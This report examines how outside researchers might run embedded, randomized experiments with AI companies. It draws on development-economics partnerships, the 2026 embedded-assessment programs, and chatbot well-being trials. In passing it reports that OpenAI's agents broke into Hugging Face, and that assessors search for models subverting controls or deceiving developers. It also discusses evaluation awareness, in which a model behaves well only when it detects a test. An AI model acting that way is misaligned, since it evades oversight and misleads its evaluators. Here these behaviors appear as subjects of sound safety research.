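# Embedded experimental partnerships as a model for external AI safety research

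## What these partnerships are and what access outside researchers have now

In an embedded experimental partnership, outside researchers work inside an organization, with access to its staff and records, to design and analyze experiments on its practices. The organization changes a practice, usually for some people and not others, so that the researchers can measure the effect. The partnership continues beyond any single study, so one result can shape the next question. The phrase is a description, not an established term.

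Economists have built embedded experimental partnerships with governments for about two decades. In the autumn of 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI began opening their offices to outside safety researchers, an arrangement that superficially resembles those partnerships.

### Random assignment and the groups that took it to governments

The usual experiment in these partnerships is a randomized controlled trial (RCT). Researchers randomly assign people, schools, villages or other units to receive a change or go without it, then compare outcomes. In a small example reported by TechDefused, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested a tutoring feature called study mode in a trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. It assigned some students to one of two variants of study mode and the rest to a control group that used standard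 online resources without AI. In microeconomics, the study-mode students scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. They also did better in neuroscience, but that difference could have been due to chance.

If the students had chosen for themselves, the diligent ones or the struggling ones might have been more likely to choose study mode, and the groups' scores would then have differed even if the tool did nothing. This is selection bias, in which a researcher mistakes a difference that already existed between groups for an effect of the tool. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in diligence, prior knowledge and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure, so a gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the tool. Observational evidence, meaning records of what happened where the researcher assigned nothing, lacks this protection, however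 many records there are.

Two organizations did much to make the method common in poverty policy. The economist Dean Karlan founded Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a nonprofit, in 2002. A year later, economists at MIT founded the research center now called the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, or J-PAL. Both test social programs by random assignment, and both soon worked with governments. Governments run the schools, clinics and benefit offices, so a researcher who wants to study a program at full size has few other options. They also hold records of what happened to people afterwards. For governments, a new program can rarely reach everyone in its first year, and drawing lots is a cheap and easily defended way to decide who goes first. It also creates a comparison group. Some of these relationships have become long-term. J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence (PAIE)* mentions an "embedded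 lab" that a researcher is building inside Peru's Ministry of Environment with help from J-PAL and IPA.

J-PAL has since applied the method to AI, launching Project AI Evidence in 2025 to bring together researchers, technology companies and organizations that adopt AI tools. According to J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good*, the first funding round, with money from Google's philanthropic arm, helped start four RCTs and four pilots in seven countries, and more than 100 researchers and practitioners had expressed interest. In one project, health workers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu use a handheld device and a machine-learning prediction to flag adults at risk of a silent heart attack, and researchers will measure whether diagnosis rates rise and whether patients follow through. In another, researchers are studying whether AI recommendations help caseworkers in the French employment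 service match jobseekers to openings. Elsewhere, J-PAL lists work closer to commercial chatbots, including a randomized evaluation in Canada of Khanmigo, the AI tutor that accompanies Khan Academy's lessons, and a US study of how a chat agent used in hiring affects demographic disparities.

So experiments on AI in everyday use already exist, and one of J-PAL's aims is to find harmful applications. But most of these projects study the effects of giving people an AI tool, and the partner is typically the government or nonprofit that adopts it. A safety researcher would often want to vary something inside the tool, such as when it refuses, what it remembers about a user or whether it suggests a break. Only OpenAI can make such changes to the version of ChatGPT that the public uses.

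### Six kinds of access

A deployed system is an AI model together with the prompts, memory, filters and interface through which the public uses it. Outsiders can access the model, the system around it, or records of either. The table lists types of access roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Kind of access | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|
| Public product | Use the deployed system as any customer does |
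| API access | Send inputs to a model by software and read its outputs |
| Usage records | Study logs of what people asked and what the system did |
| Model internals | Inspect or alter the numbers inside the model |
| Embedded assessment | Work inside the company and examine its models, records and practices, without necessarily changing anything users receive |
| Joint experiment on a deployed system | Settle with the company what some users receive and others do not, then measure the difference |

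Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues pointed out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that a public product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits can keep a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

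Paying customers have ordinary access to models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Selected evaluators get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes providing early checkpoints (saved versions of a model from before its release), models with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the write-up. METR also names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access.

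Charnock and colleagues class even this richer version as black-box access, in which the evaluator sees the model's outputs but not its inner workings. They also found that evaluators typically got days rather than weeks of access, and that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An API usually delivers the model without the rest of the deployed system, and giving testers more time would not change that. OpenAI (2026) made a related point that some of the cybersecurity tests outside evaluators run on its models use custom configurations with lowered safeguards, so they do not show how the models ordinarily behave in public. The tester also writes the inputs, so the tests do not include real users who are lonely, in a hurry or three months into a habit.

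The companies hold usage records that would show such people. Most of the records that assessors are due to see in 2026 are of another kind. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms under which staff at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will read many transcripts from training and evaluation runs, but not from the public's conversations. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article for a Ukrainian news site, that six METR researchers have internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic may redact customer data, among other categories, from METR's reports, which suggests that METR could come across some, but this falls well short of a right to study how the public uses Claude.

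Access to a model's internals depends largely on whether its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training. When the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can examine the internals. For closed models, the company's own staff and few outsiders can. Charnock and colleagues distinguish grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, from white-box access, which is full and includes fine-tuning, or further training. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, now analyzes model internals at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers and thought that this looked "a lot like" contract work. A researcher with white-box access can change a model a great deal, but only in a test copy that customers never use.

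Embedded assessment is the newest kind of access, and it grew out of a complaint that external testing came too late. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company that built it. Apollo added that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around a model, which testers can't see through an API, as on the model itself. Its example was from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident happened much earlier in development than a final-checkpoint test would have taken place.

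Anthropic announced the first of these partnerships in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with several other organizations. An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

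OpenAI's program followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks from early December. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the company had fallen far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce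 also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

That leaves the joint experiment on a deployed system, which no outside safety group has announced with a leading AI company. OpenAI's research on learning comes closest. The study-mode trial randomly varied a real product, and Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported that the company had built a framework for measuring how ChatGPT affects students. OpenAI presents it as a standard framework for longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. But this research is about education, and the trial enrolled a few hundred students preparing for exams rather than varying what ChatGPT's ordinary users received.

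### Examining a system and changing it

The rest of the report depends on the difference between the last two rows of the table. An embedded assessor examines what a company has built and how it behaves, while an experimental partner gets the company to do something different for randomly chosen people and observes the results.

The assessments announced in 2026 are of the first kind. OpenAI described its initial round, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, as covering "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use." In that round, Apollo will look for signs that models subvert the controls on them. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will judge how well the company's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Anthropic similarly expects embedded evaluators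 to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. As of early December 2026, the published terms do not provide for randomized changes to products in public use.

Assessors run experiments, but on models in test settings. METR may try to draw out bad behavior from the checkpoints it samples, and Apollo gets tools and computing power for independent tests. Embedded assessment has the first of the three parts of an experimental partnership, because the researchers are inside the company. It lacks the second, a deliberate change to what people receive. It has the beginnings of the third, since METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got this access, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.

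For the risks that prompted these programs, the gap may not matter much. To investigate whether training has taught a model to deceive its developers, an assessor can study the model without studying its users. Other risks concern the effects of AI on people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories, including "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. They recommend giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information, which would let them check a company's claims about such harms. But that access alone would not show whether the product caused the harm. If the records showed that a chatbot's heaviest users were also the most distressed, the chatbot might have caused their distress, or people who were already distressed might have used it more.

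Transluce's agreement as an assessor allows it to request further access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

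## Deciding whether a question needs an experiment on the live system

Asking a company to change its product for some users demands much more of it than asking for a login. Its engineers have to build the change, its lawyers have to approve it, and its managers have to accept whatever result comes out. The researchers may spend months negotiating and will depend on the company's goodwill afterwards. Many safety questions can be answered without changing the product, so it makes sense for researchers to work out the least access they need before looking for a partner.

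Some questions are about what a model outputs. Will it explain how to culture a pathogen if the user says it's for homework? Does it agree with a user who believes his neighbors are spying on him? A researcher with API access can send thousands of prompts like these and count how often the model complies or agrees.

Other questions are about who uses a system and how. Usage records can show how many people talk to a chatbot about suicide, and whether they do so more often over time. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviors of AI systems emerge only after release, as users adjust to the system and find unplanned uses for it. They want auditors to monitor deployed systems continuously. Such monitoring could alert a company to a rise in some harm, but it would often leave the cause unclear.

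Questions about causes are usually about the effect of a change. Suppose a company adds a warning to conversations about extreme dieting. API tests can confirm that the warning appears, and the company's logs may show that such conversations have become rarer. But some users may have moved to a rival chatbot that gives no warning, where the harm would continue without appearing in the company's logs. To find out, researchers need to assign the warning at random and ask people in both groups what they did next.

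Similarly, a safety filter that blocks nearly all dangerous requests in its first week may block far fewer once users have spent two months learning to rephrase them. Comparing these users in week nine with a group that first encounters the filter that week would measure this adaptation better than comparing weeks one and nine. Between those weeks, the model and its users may also have changed in other ways.

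An experiment can also change a model's working conditions. For example, it could test whether an AI agent skips fewer checks when its instructions say that a person will review the work. The researcher would randomize tasks rather than people. The partner needn't be an AI developer, since any business that uses agents could run the experiment on its own tasks.

### Selection bias in a worked example

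Usage records cause the most confusion because they often seem to answer questions about the effect of a change. Suppose a chatbot has an optional break reminder. In a given month, 3% of the users who have turned it on show signs of severe distress, compared with 5% of everyone else. These figures could be misread as showing that the reminder prevents two cases of severe distress for every hundred users.

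Now suppose the company runs an RCT among people who try to turn the reminder on. Half get it immediately and half have to wait a month. Distress is 3% in the first group and 3.4% in the second, so the reminder lowers distress by only 0.4 percentage points. The other 1.6 points come from selection bias: people who want a break reminder were doing better to begin with. In general:

observed difference = effect on the treated + selection bias

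(3% − 5%) = (3% − 3.4%) + (3.4% − 5%)

−2 points = −0.4 points − 1.6 points

Economists write the same thing with two potential outcomes for each person, Y₁ with the reminder and Y₀ without it, and with D = 1 for people who turn it on and D = 0 for those who don't. E stands for an average:

E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

The company's logs contain the 3% and the 5% but not the 3.4%, which is how the reminder's users would have fared without it. The logs can't contain that number because those users did have the reminder. Every statistical adjustment of ordinary records is an attempt to guess it. An RCT measures it, using people who wanted the reminder but were randomly assigned to wait.

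Selection bias can also make a helpful feature look harmful. Suppose the people who turned on the reminder were already struggling, and 6% of them would have shown distress without it. The same reminder would lower that to 5.6%, which is still above the 5% for everyone else.

### Whether rich records can replace an experiment

Internet companies know a lot about their users, so an analyst might hope to remove selection bias by matching each person who turned on the reminder with someone who didn't but who has the same age, habits and history of distress. Researchers have checked how well such matching works on Facebook, which lets advertisers run their campaigns as RCTs.

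*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 US advertising campaigns from 2015. Facebook had randomly barred some users from seeing each campaign's ads, which made it possible to calculate the true effect on the people who did see them. The researchers then discarded the barred group and tried to recover the same answer from the remaining users, only some of whom had seen the ads. In half of the campaigns, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three across all the methods they tried.

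In one retailer's campaign, the RCT found that the ads increased purchases by 73% among people who saw them. Five methods of adjustment, using the richest set of data, gave estimates of 37%, 74%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The 74% estimate was almost exactly right, but an analyst without the RCT would have had no good way to tell that it was the one to trust.

Gordon and colleagues give three reasons why people who see an ad differ from people who don't. People have to be online to see an ad, and people who are online more also buy more online. Facebook's delivery system learns which people are likely to buy and shows them the ad more often. And advertisers bid against each other, so who sees one company's ad depends partly on whom its rivals want to reach. The first two reasons have counterparts in chatbots. Heavy users come across any feature more often, and a company might show break reminders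 mainly to people whose conversations seem troubled.

Better data and newer methods didn't solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including the user's recent activity on the advertiser's site and Facebook's predictions of what the user would do. Its better method, double machine learning, uses one model to predict who will see an ad and another to predict who will buy, then estimates the ad's effect from what the two models leave unexplained. The table gives the median estimate from each approach of the increase due to the ads.

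| Outcome | RCT | Double machine learning | Matching on the predicted chance of seeing the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually did better than a raw comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad, but neither was reliable. The researchers mostly blamed the data. Who sees an ad depends on the exact state of an auction that lasts an instant, and platforms typically don't store those details. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, so storing the details of every one would be very expensive.

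A more encouraging result came from the same platform. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether people share a link because a friend shared it. Facebook had randomly hidden some friends' links from some users. People who saw a friend's link were 6.8 times as likely to share it as people from whom Facebook had hidden it. A naive comparison without the random assignment gave 28.5 times, an overestimate of 320%. Adjusting for age and gender barely helped. But adding a single fact, how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, brought the overestimate down to about 30%. With all 3,700 or so measures of past behavior, the estimate was 7.4 times, statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's answer. (Both authors disclosed significant financial interests in Facebook.)

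Records worked much better here than in the advertising study, even though that study had more facts about each user. The difference is probably due in part to what drives exposure. People see links from a website largely because they and their friends share an interest in it, and a person's past sharing is a good measure of that interest. Ads reach people through a fast-changing auction that targets those about to buy, and past behavior captures less of that process.

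The size of the effect matters too. The best estimate by Eckles and Bakshy was almost 10% too high, which is tolerable when the true effect is a factor of 6.8. But the typical ad made a purchase only 1.05 times as likely, and an error of 10% there would make a 5% increase look like one of about 15%.

But for websites that few people had shared before the study, every method of adjustment left a substantial bias, because there was hardly any past behavior to adjust for.

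The effect of a new safety feature in a chatbot is probably hard to estimate from existing records, because users have no history with the feature, the effect is likely to be small, and the company's own software may determine who sees it. For a familiar behavior with a large effect, careful analysis of records may be enough.

Outside researchers could also ask a company to share results from experiments it has already run, which is less trouble than running a new trial. In both lines of research, the researchers reused experiments that Facebook had already run, so they didn't need a new one for every question. An AI company that routinely tests changes on random groups of users may already have the comparison an outsider wants. The drawback is that the company could choose which results to share.

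### ChatGPT and loneliness

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies that together used platform records and an RCT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users. The RCT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

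The researchers randomly assigned the mode of conversation (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and the topic (personal, non-personal or chosen by the participant). They did not assign how long people talked beyond the five-minute minimum.

On the platform, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When users were randomly assigned to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these cues, and Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text conversations. The most likely explanation for the difference on the platform is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, rather than that talking aloud makes them more emotional. This is probably the clearest example so far of chatbot records suggesting a cause that an experiment then failed to confirm.

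The most alarming finding was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month. This was only a correlation, even though it came from a randomized controlled trial, because the researchers hadn't randomized how much time people spent with the chatbot. Participants who were less sociable at the start used it slightly more. The researchers adjusted for that, but they couldn't adjust for events during the month, such as a breakup, that could make someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot.

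The findings about voice are also less certain than they appear. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, though the advantage faded among heavy users. But people with a voice also talked for longer, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. Because the assigned mode partly determined how long people talked, comparing only people who spent equal time no longer compares groups made similar by random assignment.

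The trial couldn't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier overall, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly across all groups, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. The trial also had few heavy users. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day on the chatbot, barely more than the minimum. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial.

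Later trials have filled some of these gaps. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among its 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. A trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

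*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people in which researchers adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions became less enjoyable, but users showed growing signs of attachment to them. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment, so a test of only the two extremes would have missed the peak. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

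The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned some to stop using AI assistants. Those who stopped became less lonely and interacted more with other people. They presumably knew what they were giving up, and they reported their own loneliness, so expectations may account for some of the difference.

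These results may conflict less than they seem to. Taking ChatGPT away from habitual users is a different treatment from assigning people to use Replika for a study. The formula above measures the effect on the treated, who were different people in each study. Most critics worry about regular users, and *AI Deactivation* comes closer to addressing that concern. It also makes correlational work more credible, such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which found that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being.

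None of this required changing what ordinary ChatGPT users received. Even OpenAI, which could have changed it, gave special accounts to recruited volunteers instead. Phang and colleagues explain that they think users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

### Models that recognize a test

Another reason to study real use is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a tendency called evaluation awareness. Tests are often recognizable because the scenario is too neat, the company in it is obviously fictional, or the opportunity to misbehave is suspiciously convenient. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, API tests will make it look safer than it is.

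Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a gamed test. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and cut its emissions. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it. But the remedy is similar, which is to measure behavior in actual use.

An assessor who can read transcripts of a model's real work can look for misconduct that the tests missed, without randomizing anything. If the model does behave worse in real work, the reason might be that it recognizes tests, or that real tasks are longer or messier. To separate these explanations, the assessor could take real tasks and randomly add or remove the signs of a test. Someone with API access and a set of realistic tasks could run this experiment on the model without involving any users.

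Observing a model in real use also has limits. The model may suspect that real work is a test, or learn that someone monitors its real work too. Evaluators who can read the raw chain of thought, as METR could with GPT-5.6 Sol, can look for remarks about being tested, but a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. The worst behavior should also be very rare in ordinary use. Artificial tests will remain necessary for risks such as help with biological weapons, where waiting for a real request would be too dangerous, even if the model sometimes recognizes the tests.

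So evaluation awareness is a good argument for letting assessors see real transcripts. It is a weaker argument for randomized experiments on the public.

### What researchers can do without a partner

Many questions about what a change does to people can also be answered without the company. The most ambitious example is a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work that could be relevant to biological weapons. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and one of the people who ran the trial described the experience in a post for METR.

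By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether AI would also help beginners do lab work. That summer, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks they practiced basic molecular biology tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. AI seemed to help with individual steps, but it made no significant difference to whether people completed all three core tasks. This result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions.

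The treatment was access to models that were already available, so no company had to change its product. The trial also corrected an impression from written, API-style tests of the models' knowledge by measuring what beginners managed to do with the models. Forty percent of participants never even uploaded a photo for the AI to look at.

AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. The post therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, rather than one for each model, to check whether quicker tests still predict real results. This assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are bad, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights. The safeguards also need to be available in time, so companies should have them ready before a trial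 shows that they need them.

The trial was limited more by skilled staff than by money. It cost $1.9 million, roughly in line with the leading biology benchmarks, but took four people more than a year. Future trials will be harder, especially those testing whether AI helps teams of experts, because experts are difficult to recruit and their success is difficult to define. The result applies to novices using the models of mid-2025, and models have improved so much since then that we can infer little from it about what a novice could do with one today.

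Outsiders can also change what people see on a website without the owner's help. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how to do this with warning labels on social media. Volunteers install a browser extension that detects posts as they load and randomly adds a label to some of them. The extension records what the volunteers click, like and share, without changing the platform's own systems. Piccardi and colleagues used an extension in a 2025 study to reorder the posts that volunteers saw on X. In *Outer Limits* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues built a version for Reddit that inserts invented posts into the real site and intercepts any votes or comments on them, so that nothing from the experiment reaches other Reddit users.

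The same approach should work for a chatbot's website. An extension could display a break reminder after 40 minutes or put a warning above certain answers. Researchers who want to vary the chatbot's personality can build their own chatbot on an API and recruit people to use it. With an open-weight model, they can also alter the model's internals.

These methods have predictable limits. As *Open Platform Field Experiments* notes, a browser extension reaches only people who agree to install it and changes only what someone outside the company can alter. It would miss conversations in a phone app. It can't change how a company trains its model, what information the model retains about a user or which accounts the company flags. The academics who changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts around the 2020 US election needed Meta's cooperation for similar reasons. A chatbot built for a study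 has no long history with its users. People who want to misuse a model are also unlikely to volunteer for a study of whether a safeguard stops them.

A partner is therefore worth the trouble mainly when the change is deep inside the product, when the people the study needs wouldn't volunteer, or when the harm is so rare that enough cases appear only among a very large number of users. The question of how a safeguard affects users who adapt to it or leave can meet all three conditions. Even then, the company can supply only part of the answer, because its logs don't show what users do after they leave. The table starts with the questions that need the least from a company.

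| Question | Least access likely to answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give dangerous or false answers to certain inputs? | API access | The model may recognize a test, and the public product may behave differently |
| Does AI help people do something they otherwise couldn't? | Volunteers, some with an available model and some without | Out of date within months |
| Does a chatbot's tone or personality affect its users? | Volunteers using a chatbot built on an API or an open-weight model | Assigned use may differ from a habit |
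| Does a visible warning or reminder change what people do? | Volunteers with a browser extension | Misses phone apps and people who won't install it |
| Does an agent work more carefully when told that a person will check? | A business that uses agents and can randomize its own tasks | May not hold for other kinds of work |
| How many people use a chatbot in a worrying way? | Usage records | Can't establish the cause |
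| Does the model misbehave in real work but not in tests? | Transcripts of real work | Serious cases may be too rare to find |
| Did a feature that users chose for themselves help them? | Past company experiments, or detailed records if the effect is large and the behavior familiar | The company may select what it shares, and records may leave selection bias |
| Does a change to memory, refusals or default settings affect a rare harm? | Joint experiment on the deployed system | Needs very many users |
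| Does a safeguard still work after users adapt, or does it send them elsewhere? | Joint experiment lasting months, with surveys of people who leave | People who leave may not reply |

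## Finding a partner and earning its trust

A joint experiment needs an organization that can make the change, reaches enough people for researchers to measure the effect, and wants to know the answer. The last trait is probably the rarest. Many organizations are enthusiastic at first because they want an expert to certify that their program works, as Glennerster (2017) explains in *The Practicalities of Running Randomized Evaluations*, a handbook chapter based partly on her own trials. Then they realize that the result might be bad. Some recommit to finding out, while others start citing practical obstacles that they say make an evaluation impossible.

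Some obstacles are real, and a partner that has spent years building a good reputation is right to be careful with it. Glennerster suggests that researchers consider whether the partner is also trying to overcome the obstacles. If the partner keeps rejecting designs tailored to its previous objections, she advises researchers to leave, however much time they have already spent.

A good partner protects an experiment as well as permitting it. When researchers tested the effect of loans from Spandana, an Indian microcredit company, its loan officers started recruiting clients in areas that were supposed to be the control group. The experiment survived only because Spandana's founder, Padmaja Reddy, stepped in to stop them. In Glennerster's experience, the worst arrangement is one in which a funder forces a trial on an unwilling organization, which then objects to every design. Regulators could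 face the same problem if they ordered AI companies to run experiments. A law can make a company open its records, but an unwilling company has many ways to spoil an experiment.

Choosing the most enthusiastic partner also has a drawback, because that partner may be unlike the others. Glennerster cites a study of 111 trials of similar energy-saving programs across the US, which found that the programs worked better at the first ten sites than at later ones. Similarly, an AI company that volunteers for a safety experiment may have safer products or more cautious users than one that refuses.

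### How partnerships with governments form

Lasting partnerships with governments tend to start with a problem that officials already want to solve. Researchers can rarely begin by asking a government to test its most important program. Instead, they help with the officials' problem in a small, useful way, and the two sides choose the first research questions together. Research staff work from desks in the ministry, and a written agreement sets out what each side will do. The partnership then has to continue after the officials who started it have left.

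The small first task matters because trial results can take years, while officials must defend their budgets every year. Glennerster recommends giving them something sooner, such as a summary of similar programs elsewhere or a report on conditions before the program starts. The first trial can also address an easier question than whether the program works. Microcredit researchers, for instance, compared weekly with monthly repayments, which threatened lenders less than a test of whether loans help the poor. In some partnerships, trust built this way led the organization to open more of its work to testing.

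Governments usually want a memorandum of understanding, and even small decisions may need a senior official's signature. If a trial needs a leaflet, procurement rules may require competing bids from printers, which can take months, so it helps if the researchers have their own money. Officials also worry about being the first to try something. Glennerster has found that an official from another government who has been through a trial reassures them better than any researcher can.

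Someone from the research team needs to be there when strikes, budget freezes and new ideas come up. Glennerster's research assistants work in the partner's offices or visit often, and she calls them every week, even in the middle of a multi-year project.

### Peru's MineduLAB

MineduLAB, a unit within Peru's Ministry of Education that tests new policies, followed most of these steps. In 2013 Peru came last in PISA, an international comparison of 15-year-olds' skills, and the economist Jaime Saavedra became education minister. J-PAL and IPA began talks with the ministry that November. The year before, the two organizations had helped organize a commission of academics and Peruvian officials on social policy. They now explored a permanent version for education.

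According to J-PAL's *Implementación del Laboratorio de Innovación Costo-Efectiva de la Política Educativa*, from April 2014 J-PAL's staff reviewed cheap policies that had worked elsewhere. With ministry staff, they also listed the databases the ministry already kept, to see which could be used to measure a trial's results. They met with 16 of the ministry's units to look for problems worth working on. By the end of the year they had designed three trials. One would test telling students how much more they could earn with further education, another would test sending schools' results to parents and teachers, and the third would test using text messages to improve school management. The ministry's planning secretary presented the work to Saavedra, and the ministry decided to create the lab.

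In early 2015 the ministry hired a coordinator, a specialist and an analyst, so the lab's core staff worked for the government. J-PAL and IPA provided training and a part-time research manager, and three academics, including Christopher Neilson of Princeton, formed an advisory board. That August, officials and researchers together chose four more ideas to test. The lab launched publicly in April 2016, almost two and a half years after the first conversation.

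The ministry got expert help almost free. It did not pay the academics, but they got data on a whole country's schools and could publish what they found. Each trial cost very little because the outcome data came from the ministry's own records. In preliminary results presented by Hernández-Agramonte in *Minedulab Innovation Lab for Education Policy*, text messages to principals raised the share who filed reports on their maintenance spending by 4.4 percentage points, and videos about the benefits of education reduced dropout in urban areas by 18%. J-PAL's *A government innovation lab to improve education* counts nine trials by 2018. It also reports that the ministry sent the improved messages to 54,238 school administrators in 2017 and extended the program on the benefits of education to 566,659 students in 2018.

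J-PAL and IPA helped build the lab, so these are assessments of their own work. *Beyond the Hype* (2024), by On Think Tanks, an organization that studies policy research, is less flattering. Former senior staff said that the ministry had scaled up only 4 of the 21 ideas tested in their time, and that whether an idea was scaled up depended mostly on opportunity, timing and changes of leadership. A long-serving civil servant complained that nobody had consulted the ministry's existing evidence team and that the lab had pushed it aside. At first J-PAL offered research opportunities through its own network, and Peruvian researchers struggled to fund trials themselves. So the lab had few local allies once Saavedra and two like-minded successors had left, and its influence faded.

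Much of this evidence comes from private conversations, but it fits the lab's public record. In late 2024 the newest publication on its website was from 2018. The lab did survive, outlasting six presidents and twelve education ministers by 2023. A similar unit in Peru's Ministry of Development and Social Inclusion kept its position through the same political upheaval. On Think Tanks believes this was partly because the law governing that ministry sets out the unit's function, whereas MineduLAB was an addition that depended on its sponsors.

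The lab's low cost also had a drawback. Hernández-Agramonte and Espinoza Iglesias (2023), who worked at IPA and MineduLAB, argue that quick, inexpensive results won over senior officials but restricted what the lab could try. School records make it easy to test text messages and videos, but not solutions to harder problems, such as how to improve children's development in remote areas.

### Tamil Nadu and Gujarat

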